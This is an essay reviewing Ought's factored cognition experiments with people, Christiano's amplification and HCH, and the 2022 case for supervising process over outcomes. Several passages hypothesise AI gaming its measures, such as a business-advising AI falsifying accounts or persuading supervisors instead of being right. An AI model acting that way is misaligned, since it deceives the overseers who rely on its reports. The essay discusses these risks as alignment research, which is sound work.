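# Ought's factored cognition experiments and the case for supervising process instead of outcomes

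## What Ought wanted to find out

Ought was a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco. It studied whether a group can do hard thinking by splitting it into small pieces and giving each piece to someone who never sees the whole task. Ought called this factored cognition. Some proposals for making advanced AI safe depend on splitting up hard thinking this way, and they would lose much of their appeal if it didn't work, even if they were safe. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former cognitive science researcher at Stanford, founded the lab. Until the end of 2019, it tested the idea mostly on people. In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, Ought's chief operating officer, argued that developers should build AI from understandable steps and supervise those steps rather than train on final results.

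### Work that nobody can grade

In machine learning, a program produces an output, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. This works when the score is easy to get right. Stuhlmüller's June 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* gives winning a game of Go and persuading someone to buy a book as examples. Finding a book that will actually help someone is harder to score, because much of the difficulty is in working out what would count as success.

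His main example was a person choosing between laser eye surgery and glasses. Many experts, human or machine, could advise this person, but suppose they care only about the score the person gives their answer. They then have more reason to be convincing than to be right. One says that the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, another that the surgery will pay for itself within ten years, and both sound plausible to the person asking. Waiting for the outcome doesn't help when it is years away and hard to interpret even then. Checking the experts' reasoning is also hard, because people consult experts who know more than they do.

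Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sat on Ought's board, told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that he uses "alignment" to mean that an AI is "trying to do what you want it to do". Training an AI on a score that people cannot assign properly does not ensure this. In 2019, Stuhlmüller thought the harm from poor proxies was modest, but that the gap between the proxies and what people want could grow large in the long run. His example of a poor proxy was Facebook maximising attention instead of value to the user.

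In 2019 a reader asked Christiano whether economists, who have studied delegation to self-interested experts for decades, had already solved the problem. He replied that in their models, someone can usually observe at least part of the outcome eventually. He thought real institutions rely on trusted experts, on a trusted person who can follow an expert's explanation, or on monitoring what works. He knew of none that did well without any of these.

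### Amplification and HCH

Christiano proposed giving help to a thinker whom people trust but who is too limited for the job. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project's overview page, explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question. One step of amplification gives the person 100 assistants, all copies of that person with the same ability and motivation. Each assistant also has fifteen minutes, but they run so fast that their answers arrive immediately. In the next step, every assistant gets 100 assistants too. The tree then holds 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 people, who each work for at most fifteen minutes but together do roughly 2,500 hours of thinking.

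The eye-surgery question, slightly adapted from Stuhlmüller's talk, shows how the work moves through such a tree:

1. Anna receives the question "Should this person get laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses?" She cannot research it in fifteen minutes, so she writes two sub-questions.
2. Ben receives "Which factors does the most recent clinical trial mention?" He sees the trial and nothing of Anna's problem. If the trial is too long, he splits it and passes the parts to further assistants. He sends back a short list.
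3. Carla receives "Which factors do the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss?" and sends back "appearance, cost and risk of complications".
4. Anna reads both replies. She asks other assistants how surgery and glasses compare on each factor, weighs what comes back, and answers the original question.

In January 2016 Christiano described the limit of this process and called it HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". He imagined a person, Hugh, with a question-answering machine that perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer with access to the machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of Hugh, who consults another copy, and so on without end. If H(X) stands for the answers Hugh gives with the help of X, then HCH satisfies HCH = H(HCH). Nobody can build HCH, but Christiano offered it as the most precise specification he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", while acknowledging that it had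 plenty of problems.

Even finite trees soon become too large to run. If everyone has just two assistants, a tree of n levels needs on the order of 2ⁿ people. Christiano's training scheme avoids this by alternating amplification with distillation. In amplification, a person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model, Aₙ. In distillation, developers train the next model, Aₙ₊₁, to give the answers of this combined system, H(Aₙ), directly. Each round takes about as much work as running one small tree, but if the imitation is faithful, the model after n rounds answers as a tree of about n levels would.

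When Stuhlmüller presented the project in spring 2018, he said that distillation in rich domains would need much better machine learning than existed at the time, and that it almost certainly would not work in some domains. He later cautioned that the trained model is a large neural network that reproduces the tree's answers but not its individual steps, so someone still has to verify that it learned the behaviour the tree demonstrated.

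### The factored cognition hypothesis

All of this assumes the factored cognition hypothesis, the claim that people can carry out complex thinking as a collection of small sub-tasks, each solvable by someone who doesn't know the whole. Each sub-task is self-contained, meaning that the worker can do it properly using only the question, the material that comes with it, and the answers to any sub-questions the worker chooses to ask. The worker has no memory of earlier stages and need not know what the answer is for. Ought calls such sub-tasks "mostly context-free". They can't be entirely so, because the wording of a question always carries some context.

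A self-contained task can still involve a long text or list, because Ought's designs let workers pass pointers, which are references that a worker can open piece by piece. For example, someone can ask why the protagonist of a novel crashed the car and include a pointer to the novel instead of its full text.

In a 2018 presentation, Stuhlmüller split the hypothesis into a weaker and a stronger claim. The weaker claim is that, for essentially all important tasks, factored cognition can match what a single person achieves by working for a long time. The stronger claim is that sufficiently large trees can outdo any other systematic way of solving problems.

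In one sense the method has no upper limit, because people answering small questions can together execute any algorithm. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, tested this on a prototype that records human actions and reuses them. Ought (2018) reported in its year-end update that after Elkins worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, the prototype could evaluate every later expression without human help. Since the tree can run any procedure, factored cognition will fail on a problem only if the people, each working on a short task, cannot find the right one.

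The presentation gave some examples of where this might happen. A student who reaches an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook has already solved dozens of easier ones, and in doing so has built up concepts and intuitions that a newcomer can't acquire in fifteen minutes. People give up on a puzzle, sleep, and then think of the answer in the shower. Fact-checkers weigh evidence intuitively and struggle to explain how they do it. Stuhlmüller hoped that in such cases workers would first ask the tree "What approach should we take?", spend a large budget on that question, and only then carry out the answer. He conceded that he did not quite know how to replace the student's slow, implicit learning.

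### Trustworthy, and capable enough to compete

A system assembled this way might not stay trustworthy, because thousands of sensible steps might add up to something that no sensible person would endorse. Or it might stay trustworthy but not perform very well.

Stuhlmüller argued that this approach deserved some trust because any bad outcome would have to come from a sequence of reasoning steps that humans had endorsed. He called this a better starting point than training on results alone, but far from a guarantee. He did not know, among other things, whether a very large tree would behave stably or swing wildly with small changes in how it began.

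The other worry is competitiveness, meaning whether a safer way of building AI produces systems about as capable and cheap as the less safe alternative. Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse. A developer who always refuses such proposals gives up a large range of things the AI could do, and may fall behind developers who approve them.

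The factored cognition hypothesis mainly concerns competitiveness. If it is false for some important kind of thinking, such as forming new scientific concepts, a tree of perfectly honest people would give poor answers there, and so would a model that imitates the tree. Even if the hypothesis is true, distillation still has to work efficiently enough to be practical, and whether the system can be trusted remains an open question. After the 2018 talk, Stuhlmüller similarly described factored cognition as a research question relevant to alignment, not an approach to alignment on its own.

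Easing one worry can also worsen the other. Christiano observed in 2016 that making the human in HCH more guarded makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests. He did not know whether practical versions of HCH would match the raw ability of the models inside them. He guessed that a version trained to maximise a human's evaluation probably would, and that one built on predicting what the human would say probably wouldn't.

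### Why Ought ran the tests on people

Ought tried two forms of factored cognition. Factored generation splits up the work of producing an answer, and factored evaluation splits up the work of judging an answer someone else has produced. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) illustrates both with a toy task. In factored generation, a participant lists all the nouns in a sentence, while in factored evaluation, the participant says whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to that request. If people could judge an expert system's outputs piece by piece, developers could use the system however opaque it was.

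Either form could in principle have used language models as the workers. But the models of 2018 and 2019 weren't capable enough, so Ought needed people for open-ended reasoning. It did test GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. A system built on GPT-2 split multi-step factual questions into parts, looked up the parts on Google and got about 30% of the questions right. On estimation puzzles, such as how much all the world's beards weigh, the model's steps matched human ones 15% of the time. Ought considered these results weak evidence that training models to decompose questions might be promising.

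Christiano also saw value in using people as stand-ins for AI, as he explained in July 2019 when he made the case for funding Ought. He was a donor and board member, so he was not a neutral judge. He thought human experts were often a useful analogy for powerful AI systems, and that his best guess at a solution to alignment could literally involve training AI to replace the participants. He wanted factored evaluation to work well at scale before AI became powerful enough to participate, partly because early trials might lead him to revise the scheme heavily or reject it while there was still room for error. He also expected some benefit even if his picture of alignment was wrong, because people delegate open-ended work to one another badly too.

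### From experiments to a company

Records differ on when Ought began. Cause IQ's *Ought*, a nonprofit directory entry, gives 2016 as the year of formation. The earliest tax return in ProPublica's *Ought Inc* covers the year to February 2018 and shows revenue of $118,275, with Stuhlmüller as president and Christiano and the researcher Owain Evans on the board. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* still called Ought a new organisation in May 2018, when the funder recommended a grant of $525,000. The legal entity probably came first, and most of the work followed.

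In July 2018, Ought reported two software prototypes and only informal experiments with single users (Ought, 2018). It began experiments with several participants at once in the second half of the year. In March 2019 the lab switched from factored generation to factored evaluation, and Byun joined that June. Ought wound down its work with human participants at the end of 2019. LessWrong's *Ought* index dates the report on evaluating arguments to January 2020, and an account of the relay experiments, in which strangers took ten-minute turns at one problem, to July 2020.

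By then the reason for using people had weakened. OpenAI released GPT-3 on 11 June 2020, and Byun and Stuhlmüller's essay for the OECD begins its account of the research assistant Elicit with that release. In December 2020, Ought invited outsiders to test an assistant built on GPT-3. Elicit developed into a tool that helps researchers search, summarise and understand scientific papers, and by April 2022 Ought presented it as a system that supervises reasoning instead of outcomes. Ought also continued its work on factored cognition in software, and in September 2022 it published a programming library and a tutorial for building question-splitting programs out of language models.

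In September 2023 Ought announced that it had spun Elicit off as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission (Ought, 2023). Ought sold the company its intellectual property, transferred most of its staff and kept an equity stake. Stuhlmüller became Elicit's chief executive. Elicit said it had $9 million in seed funding and reached more than 200,000 researchers a month. Ought's board expected the nonprofit to do very little for the next few years, but said Ought might resume activities if Elicit returned profits to its investors.

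## The experiments with people, 2018 to 2020

Ought ran four studies with people between September 2018 and the end of 2019. In one, programmers took turns working on puzzles, and in another, small teams split up reading questions. In the next two, participants judged answers instead of producing them, first in a game with two rival experts and later in an experiment on short written arguments. Only the last experiment produced accuracy figures.

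### Relay: ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber, a contractor for Ought, ran a project called Relay. Programmers worked one after another on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematics and programming. One of the easier problems is to count the ways of writing one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received only the problem. After ten minutes that player left, and a new player took over the shared notes and code. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer. Goldhaber expected that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

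In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, worked for about 48 hours in total and solved four. But the average problem got only 70 minutes of work, based on a slightly earlier count by Ought of 281 turns, or about seven per problem. Newcomers spent part of that time catching up.

The longest chain had 41 players. They made substantial progress, but one line of the program recorded the first digit of each number incorrectly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Ten minutes was too short to understand a program of that size and find the bug.

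One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and needing the whole turn to read it. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a task that made sense on its own, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. The factored cognition hypothesis depends on sub-tasks like this. Some players learned to spend part of their turn restating the problem, writing tests or listing next steps for later players.

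Ought made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, so nobody knows how much slower Relay was. Some players could not have solved the problems even with unlimited time. Goldhaber and the researcher Owain Evans concluded only that Relay with inexperienced players was probably less efficient than ordinary work. Relay was also a loose test of factored cognition, because every player could see the whole problem and did not have to split it.

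### Mosaic: reading questions in 90-second pieces

Ought built a web app called Mosaic that forced people to split their work. A participant saw a single workspace containing a question, and could answer it or pass parts of it to others as sub-questions. Each workspace had a time budget, which the participant could divide among the sub-questions.

Over two months in late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions with seven to ten people each. The participants came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies AI risk) and similar organisations. In all but one session they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds per workspace.

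Ought estimated that questions which take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least 1 to 2 hours this way, or roughly twelve times as long. It did not specify whether this was clock time or the team's combined working time. If it was clock time and eight people were working at once, their combined working time would be closer to a hundred times what one person needs. The teams solved only a few of the questions they attempted, though Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

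Some of the slowness came from the design. The 90-second limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer limits on how much text could pass in and out of a workspace, for example 400 characters. Ought also introduced "oracles", participants with full information and no time limit. Oracles answered the sub-questions that people could obviously split up, so that the other participants could work on those where this was in doubt. The teams also had not settled on basic practices, such as whether to use up a time budget or hand back what was left.

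Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and added that the sessions had probably not reached the hard core of the problem. That seems right, because an SAT passage is short and contains what the reader needs. The sessions therefore did not test cases like the mathematics student who slowly builds up new concepts.

### The judge who could not read the review

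Ought moved from factored generation to factored evaluation in March 2019, partly because producing any interesting answer piece by piece took an extremely large tree. Ought could have shrunk the trees by letting oracles fill in most branches and adversaries choose which ones to expand, but this would already have been close to factored evaluation.

Ought also reasoned that if experts can already produce good answers, it is wasteful to rebuild their abilities out of small pieces. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a finished Sudoku. Finally, factored generation gives a model examples to imitate in training, but a model that can't imitate them exactly also needs to learn which of its imperfect attempts are better. Factored evaluation provides a score for each attempt.

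The new experiments were a game in which a judge had to decide what a reviewer for Pitchfork, a music magazine, thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, which was never the whole review. Two experts who had read all of it each proposed an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to make the judge accept a wrong but plausible answer. Neither could lie about the review's exact wording or where a quotation appeared in it.

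The judge could ask up to six questions before deciding. Both experts answered each question, and a different judge, following the same rules, then had to work out which of the two answers was honest. The process stopped only when judges chose an answer without asking any questions.

By October 2019, more than 60 people were working on these experiments for a total of over 150 hours a week, but the trees still grew too large. If every judge uses all six questions, three levels require 258 further decisions (6 + 36 + 216). In the most extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments and 42 sub-questions over more than two months, and the first judge still had no answer. Ought then changed the rules so that the two experts agreed on a single path through the tree and conceded everything else. This made trees easier to finish but left most of the argument unexamined.

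In October 2019, Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. Many of the strategies people used were suited to little beyond Pitchfork reviews and the rules of the game, though Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question, which could let the malicious expert win, so Ought began giving the same sub-task to several people and pooling their answers. It also decided to have its own staff devise strategies and test them on very small trees first. One promising strategy was to have the experts write out their whole argument in a standard format before anyone judged it.

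### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's last experiment, published in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, used arguments of this kind. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident in judging the claim true or false, and Ought treated that judgment as the correct answer.

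The expert then built a claim tree, with subclaims to support the main claim and quotations to support the subclaims. When the main claim was false, the expert had to argue for something they did not believe. A second expert added rebuttals, which could only be quotations from the review.

Each judge saw one step of the tree, without the review or the other steps. Some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely the subclaim was. Both groups gave their estimates as percentages.

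Ought turned these percentages into a verdict on the main claim. At least four people rated each step, and the step passed if a chosen percentile of their ratings was above a chosen threshold. For ratings of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, for example, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. The main claim counted as true only if every step passed. Ought chose this strict rule because it cared most about not accepting false claims.

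Experts wrote 51 trees. Ought analyzed the 49 that had enough ratings, of which 24 had true main claims and 25 had false ones. Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the trees also had subclaims and averaged 4.2 steps to judge. The three versions received 2,722 judgments in total.

Ought chose the cut-offs separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. The table shows the results with those cut-offs. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right.

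| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The accuracy figures rise with depth, but they are weak evidence that depth helps. Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, which inflates the accuracy in all three columns. At depth 0 the judges had no basis for judging the claims, and their median rating was 50% for both true and false ones. The fitted cut-offs still gave an accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim.

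The gap between depths 1 and 2 is also small. The method was right about 33 of 51 trees at depth 1 and 34 of 49 at depth 2. The counts for depths 0 and 1 each add up to 51 trees instead of 49. Some judges at depth 2 also had more text to read. Ought acknowledged that it had not shown depth 2 to be better.

The three other cut-offs that Ought listed for depth 2 gave lower accuracies of 0.67, 0.59 and 0.55. The best results came from using the 1st percentile, which in effect let the most sceptical judge decide each step. This worked because most judges were too trusting. Their average rating was above 50% for most steps, even those with false claims. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

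The ratings still contained some signal. When Ought took the 25th percentile of the ratings for each step, nine trees with false main claims had a step below 25%, compared with one tree with a true main claim. So judges who saw only a fragment of an argument could sometimes find the bad step. But Ought's staff had written the claims and the trees, and had picked claims that suited trees of depth 2, so other claims might well be harder.

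### What a short quotation leaves out

Ought also looked at individual mistakes. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. Errors by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the twelve rejections, and more careful quality control might have prevented some of them. Other mistakes came from splitting up the text.

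In one review, the critic describes a film about Ruth, a decent woman who puts up with one indignity after another. She deals with an old racist at the nursing home where she works. A man in a pickup truck blows black smoke into a traffic jam. In a bar, a stranger who seems nice gives away the plot of her new book. The whole paragraph makes the film sound good, but no single sentence gives much evidence of its quality, so a judge who receives one or two sentences can't tell what the critic thinks.

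Short quotations also made some false claims look true. In another tree, the claim was that a film features high-school activists, and the quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, as other parts of the review made clear. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full review, Ought described such cases as

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The claim looks likely given the quotation alone but very unlikely given the whole review. The second expert often could not correct the impression left by the quotation, because a rebuttal had to fit into about 200 characters and the relevant context might be scattered over 5,000.

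Sometimes the problem was missing evidence. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading. None established that the reviewer was glad because of the politics, and in fact the reviewer admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked this gap, and a quotation could not have shown it to them. Ought proposed allowing claims in rebuttals and using larger trees with simpler steps, but had not tested either remedy.

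### Why longer arguments are harder

If one failed step is enough to reject a claim, larger trees will tend to reject more true claims. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each step of a true claim passes with probability 0.81, independently of the others. A tree with n steps then passes with probability 0.81ⁿ. For 4.2 steps this is about 41%, close to the recall of 0.42 that Ought observed at depth 2. For 20 steps it is 1.5%, so the method would reject nearly every true claim that needed an argument that long.

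If each step instead passed with probability 0.99, about 82% of true 20-step claims would pass. Majority voting could also help. If five judges voted on each step, and each was right with probability 0.81 independently of the others, the step would pass about 95% of the time and the 20-step tree about 35% of the time. With fifteen judges, the tree would pass about 94% of the time.

Voting corrects mistakes best when judges err independently, but Ought's judges tended to err in the same direction. More votes don't help when a quotation misleads everyone who reads it. Deliberate deception makes the problem worse. *Debate update*, a report on separate experiments with human judges and debaters, found that a dishonest debater could often hide a fatal error in an argument. If none of the judges can find the error, they will all vote to accept the argument.

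### How much this counts against factored cognition

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that the outcome had been predictable from ordinary working life. He said anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people knows that humans are bad at splitting up cognitive work. He gave the example of a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract together. The owner knows what the contract is for and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who is also an expert in contract law would usually write a better one alone. He thought people still had no good general solution to this problem, though they had for centuries had strong financial reasons to find one.

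Wentworth took Relay as confirmation. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that groups succeeded when one person eventually ignored them and solved the whole problem in a single turn. This can't be true of every success, because on one problem three players quickly built on each other's work and reached the right answer.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, objected that companies are a poor guide to HCH, Christiano's imagined tree of people who consult copies of themselves. Employees have different interests and cost a lot, while the copies would share one set of values and be cheap to add. Wentworth replied that good intentions would not be enough, because in a huge tree the messages people found most compelling would spread furthest, whether or not they were correct.

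Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, had predicted before anyone played Relay that a hard problem would take more than 50 times as long that way. He was still more hopeful about AI systems, because developers who use one model for every position in the tree have to work out a good procedure only once, whereas a company has to train each employee in it. Wentworth accepted this point and said that testing such procedures on people should therefore be a high priority. Shah also argued that an enormous tree could use strategies that no human organisation could, but Wentworth found this less convincing, since real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

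Shah had also argued that small groups of people would probably fail at hard textbook exercises even if amplification eventually worked. As he understood it, Ought chose experiments whose success would be informative, not ones whose failure would refute the idea. This is a fair defence against Wentworth's use of Relay, where most players had little practice and nobody had taught them a procedure. We can't infer from a tree with four steps what a tree with billions of people would do. But the same defence makes factored cognition hard to test on people. The most useful positive result would have been accuracy that clearly rose with depth, and Ought did not get it.

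Ought had hoped to go on to deeper trees and to claims about whole collections of books. Evans (2020) shared the claim-tree results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. Wei Dai later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive, and asked why no more had appeared and what this implied for alignment schemes that depend on factored cognition. Nobody replied there. While the human experiments were still under way, Stuhlmüller said they were meant to improve the set-up, not to gather data on whether factored cognition works. He later described Ought's work with language models as "the natural continuation" of those experiments.

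## The 2022 argument for supervising process

In April 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for supervising process in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which places machine learning systems on a spectrum. Process-based systems, at one end, consist of sub-tasks that people can understand, and people supervise their steps directly. Developers optimise outcome-based systems, at the other end, as a whole for good final results.

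Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that work on process-based systems should start early. They said these systems can help with tasks whose results nobody can observe in time, and leave no measure of results for a powerful AI to game. They added that both process-based and outcome-based systems are hard to replace once people depend on them, especially outcome-based ones, and that nobody yet knew which kind would dominate. They said almost none of this argument was new, and mainly credited Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, a DeepMind researcher, for anything new in it.

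### One question, three designs

Suppose someone asks whether iron supplements would help or harm them. In an outcome-based design, developers train a neural network to turn questions into answers. The network may also retrieve documents, but training adjusts the retrieval, like everything else, to make the final answers score well.

A process-based design divides the work among several networks. One turns the question into web searches, another picks relevant extracts from the results, and a third condenses a long answer into a short one. Developers train each network separately, using examples of people doing its task or people's feedback on its attempts. A supervisor can tell whether a search is sensible without knowing the final answer.

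An intermediate design keeps the separate networks, but the one that writes searches learns whichever searches lead to highly rated final answers instead of imitating people. Ought puts WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answers questions by browsing the web, in this category. People can still read the searches, but nobody has trained the network to write good ones. If raters like confident answers, it could learn to look for pages that sound confident. Ought expected most real systems to fall in this middle range.

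Dividing a system into parts is therefore not enough to make it process-based. MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, has three networks with meaningful names:

- The representation network h turns an observation o into an internal state, s = h(o).
- The dynamics network g takes a state and a move a and produces the next state, g(s, a).
- The prediction network f takes a state and estimates its value and which moves to consider, f(s).

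Training adjusts all three networks together so that they predict good moves, and the state need not resemble a position a player would recognise, even though this looks like a program with a readable model of the game inside it. If T is any reversible scrambling of the state, then replacing h(o) with T(h(o)), g(s, a) with T(g(T⁻¹(s), a)), and f(s) with f(T⁻¹(s)) leaves every prediction the same, so training on rewards alone does not favour the readable version.

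The same thing happens on a smaller scale inside every neural network, so even a process-based system contains opaque parts. In a question-and-answer thread in August 2022, Ought said it did not expect to avoid end-to-end training entirely but thought reducing it would help. It wanted to combine small networks, each with a narrow job that people could check.

### Two benefits that depend on splitting the task

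People already trust some work without having seen the results of similar work. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to function because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Ought wanted AI that people could trust in the same way for alignment research, policy and forecasts spanning decades.

Results are easy to collect for some tasks, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation. They are difficult or impossible to collect for others, such as predicting a vaccine's effects after thirty years. If AI learns only from results, it will improve fastest at the first kind of task. Ought wanted to shift the balance towards the second kind, and described this benefit as better "differential capabilities".

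The other benefit of supervising process is that it gives an AI less reason to game its results. Ought gives the example of an AI that advises a business. Developers could use financial returns to train it to make decisions that look good in hindsight, but a sufficiently capable adviser might find it easier to falsify the accounts than to earn the money. A process-based adviser would instead learn to propose decisions that a human supervisor, using AI tools to evaluate them, approves in advance. Later results would not affect its training, so tampering with them would not help it in training.

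But an adviser can also game the supervisor's approval, because it has a reason to be convincing, like the rival experts on laser eye surgery. Ought proposes making each step small enough to judge and each network too limited to hide much. It calls this "safety by construction", but claims only that people might be able to avoid the failure if they understood the role of every component.

Both benefits therefore depend on factored cognition, which Ought calls the fundamental problem to solve. If nobody can split a thirty-year forecast into steps small enough to supervise, the first benefit disappears. Developers could still approve large steps they don't fully understand, but they would then lose much of the protection against gaming.

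The experiments with people had not settled whether factored cognition works. In August 2022, Ought called the findings brittle and said they depended heavily on assumptions about the task. When an experiment failed, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the method was wrong or the task was unsuitable. The 2022 argument is about why factored cognition would be valuable, and it adds no evidence that it works.

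### What end-to-end training does better

Ought grants that developers could almost always do better on any one metric by training end to end. They could take a finished process-based system, measure its overall results, and adjust every part to improve them. Designs in which each part keeps its understandable role are a subset of all designs, so the best of them can't score higher than the best design overall. This doesn't show how large the gap is, or whether the metric measures what people want. For a thirty-year forecast, there may be no usable metric.

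In vision and language, where metrics did exist, research began with structured systems, but end-to-end systems replaced them. In 2022, Ought described the structured systems as much worse and said it did not know how to make them competitive on standard benchmarks. It added that DeepMind and OpenAI had better tools for training on results than for collecting feedback on process, and tended to prefer training on results even where it worked worse.

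Ought judged the race between process-based and outcome-based systems undecided overall, though it said process-based systems were currently "ahead". It meant that most of the world's software used little machine learning, and mainly for small, understandable steps such as ranking search results. That lead reflects how much ordinary software exists, and is little evidence of which design wins when both are available.

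The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, expected the loss of capability to become very large as AI grew more powerful. He mostly examined a related proposal by Holden Karnofsky, in which an AI can think unobserved for hours as long as people judge its plans before it acts. His example was move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which worked for reasons people could not follow. Supervisors who reward only what looks good to them in advance would train an AI not to make such moves.

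Byrnes thought that Ought's version depended more on limiting how much hidden thinking each part does. He wrote that strict limits would remove his worry about secret plans but make him doubt that the AI could do much useful work. He acknowledged that the limits might not hurt the performance of 2023's AI, and might even help it, and that his view rested on assumptions about how later systems would work. His objection is still serious for Ought, because keeping the parts small could weaken the system as well as make it easier to trust.

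### Which design is hard to leave

Ought calls a design an "attractor" if it is hard to abandon once people adopt it. Outcome-based training is an attractor because someone can always improve a metric by tuning all the parts together. The parts then gradually lose their separate meanings, and people can no longer check them one at a time.

Ought suggested that an advanced process-based system might resist this pressure by policing itself:

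1. One part of the system suggests actions and gives reasons for them.
2. It proposes changing some of the system's weights because this improves the overall results, although it makes the system harder to understand.
3. Another part checks the proposal and its reasoning for errors.
4. That part rejects the change, because every component must keep a role that makes sense without reference to the overall goal.

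In the question-answering example, the change might be to retune the network that picks extracts so that final answers get higher ratings. The checker would reject the change if it made the network stop picking the most relevant extracts. Ought admitted that this makes process-based systems a much weaker attractor than outcome-based ones. The story covers only individual systems, and it depends on a fairly clear distinction between parts that have a role of their own and parts that don't.

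In a comment on the post, Ivan Vendrov agreed that the rule would work but asked why the people maintaining the system would include it, since they would face strong pressure to optimise for results. Someone replied that a system optimised only for results might behave badly in unfamiliar situations, which maintainers would want to avoid for their own sake. That gives them a reason to test the system and keep some insight into it, but not to reject every change that blurs a part's role.

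Vendrov also doubted that process-based systems stay easier to understand as they grow. He thought that if he knew what outcome and environment developers had optimised a machine learning system for, he could probably predict its behaviour better than that of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. Carefully chosen inputs can break both, but they are probably easier to generate automatically for the machine learning system, and so easier to guard against. He therefore found it plausible that people should use their limited supervision to specify the desired outcome better.

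Vendrov's comparison works best when the stated outcome is close to what people want and the environment stays familiar. Ought was most worried about cases where neither holds. But Vendrov is right that people can understand every part of a system without understanding the whole. In Ought's own claim trees, judges had accepted subclaims that did not together establish the main claim. Ought argued in August 2022 that smaller models and better-specified tasks make the parts easier to align, but this does not explain how thousands of parts behave together.

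Vendrov thought that process-based systems could still win, for a different reason. A company building a robotic arm could train one network to turn camera images directly into motor commands. Or it could connect a general vision network to a general action network, with a shared way of representing objects between them. Many other companies could use the same two networks and share the cost of training them, so by this reasoning the modular design should be cheaper, at least while training costs more than running the system.

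As evidence, Vendrov pointed out that in language processing, nobody outside the big companies trained models from scratch. But he wasn't sure whether models adapted from those companies' models were as safe as process-based systems or only as safe as outcome-based ones. This is a gap in his alternative, because reusing parts saves money, but a reusable part can be a huge network that nobody understands. The researcher Eric Drexler had a similar idea, in which AI consists of many services with clear roles, each optimised on its own results, and Ought placed it in the middle of its spectrum.

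### Switching after something goes wrong

Ought expected that if early advanced AI caused trouble, it would become clear that supervising process was better. If process-based systems were good enough by then to be a realistic option, Ought thought people would probably switch to them for the most important and high-stakes uses. Process-based systems therefore would not have to outcompete outcome-based ones early on.

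Ought is concerned about AI that makes bad results look good, and the better an AI is at this, the harder the problem is to notice. A useful warning would therefore have to come from systems that game the measures used to evaluate them clumsily enough to get caught.

People would also have to draw the right conclusion. A developer who catches an AI falsifying records could secure the records, penalise the behaviour, or define the desired outcome more carefully, as Vendrov proposed. Each would probably be quicker than rebuilding the system and might make the problem seem solved.

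Process-based systems could be a realistic option without fully matching outcome-based ones. A hospital might accept slightly worse answers if its staff could check them. How much worse depends on the use, and outcome-based systems would keep improving in the meantime. Research can influence this part of the argument most, so Ought wanted to develop the know-how for process-based systems in advance.

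The last step conflicts with the attractor claim. If outcome-based systems are the hardest to leave, people would have to abandon them just when they depend on them most. Ought thought that norms and laws, perhaps similar to existing rules on algorithmic transparency, might help process-based systems. Elsewhere, Ought says it would likely be good enough if most systems were largely process-based when AI transforms the economy. A switch only in high-stakes uses would fall short of that, and a very capable system trained on outcomes for a minor task could still do damage.

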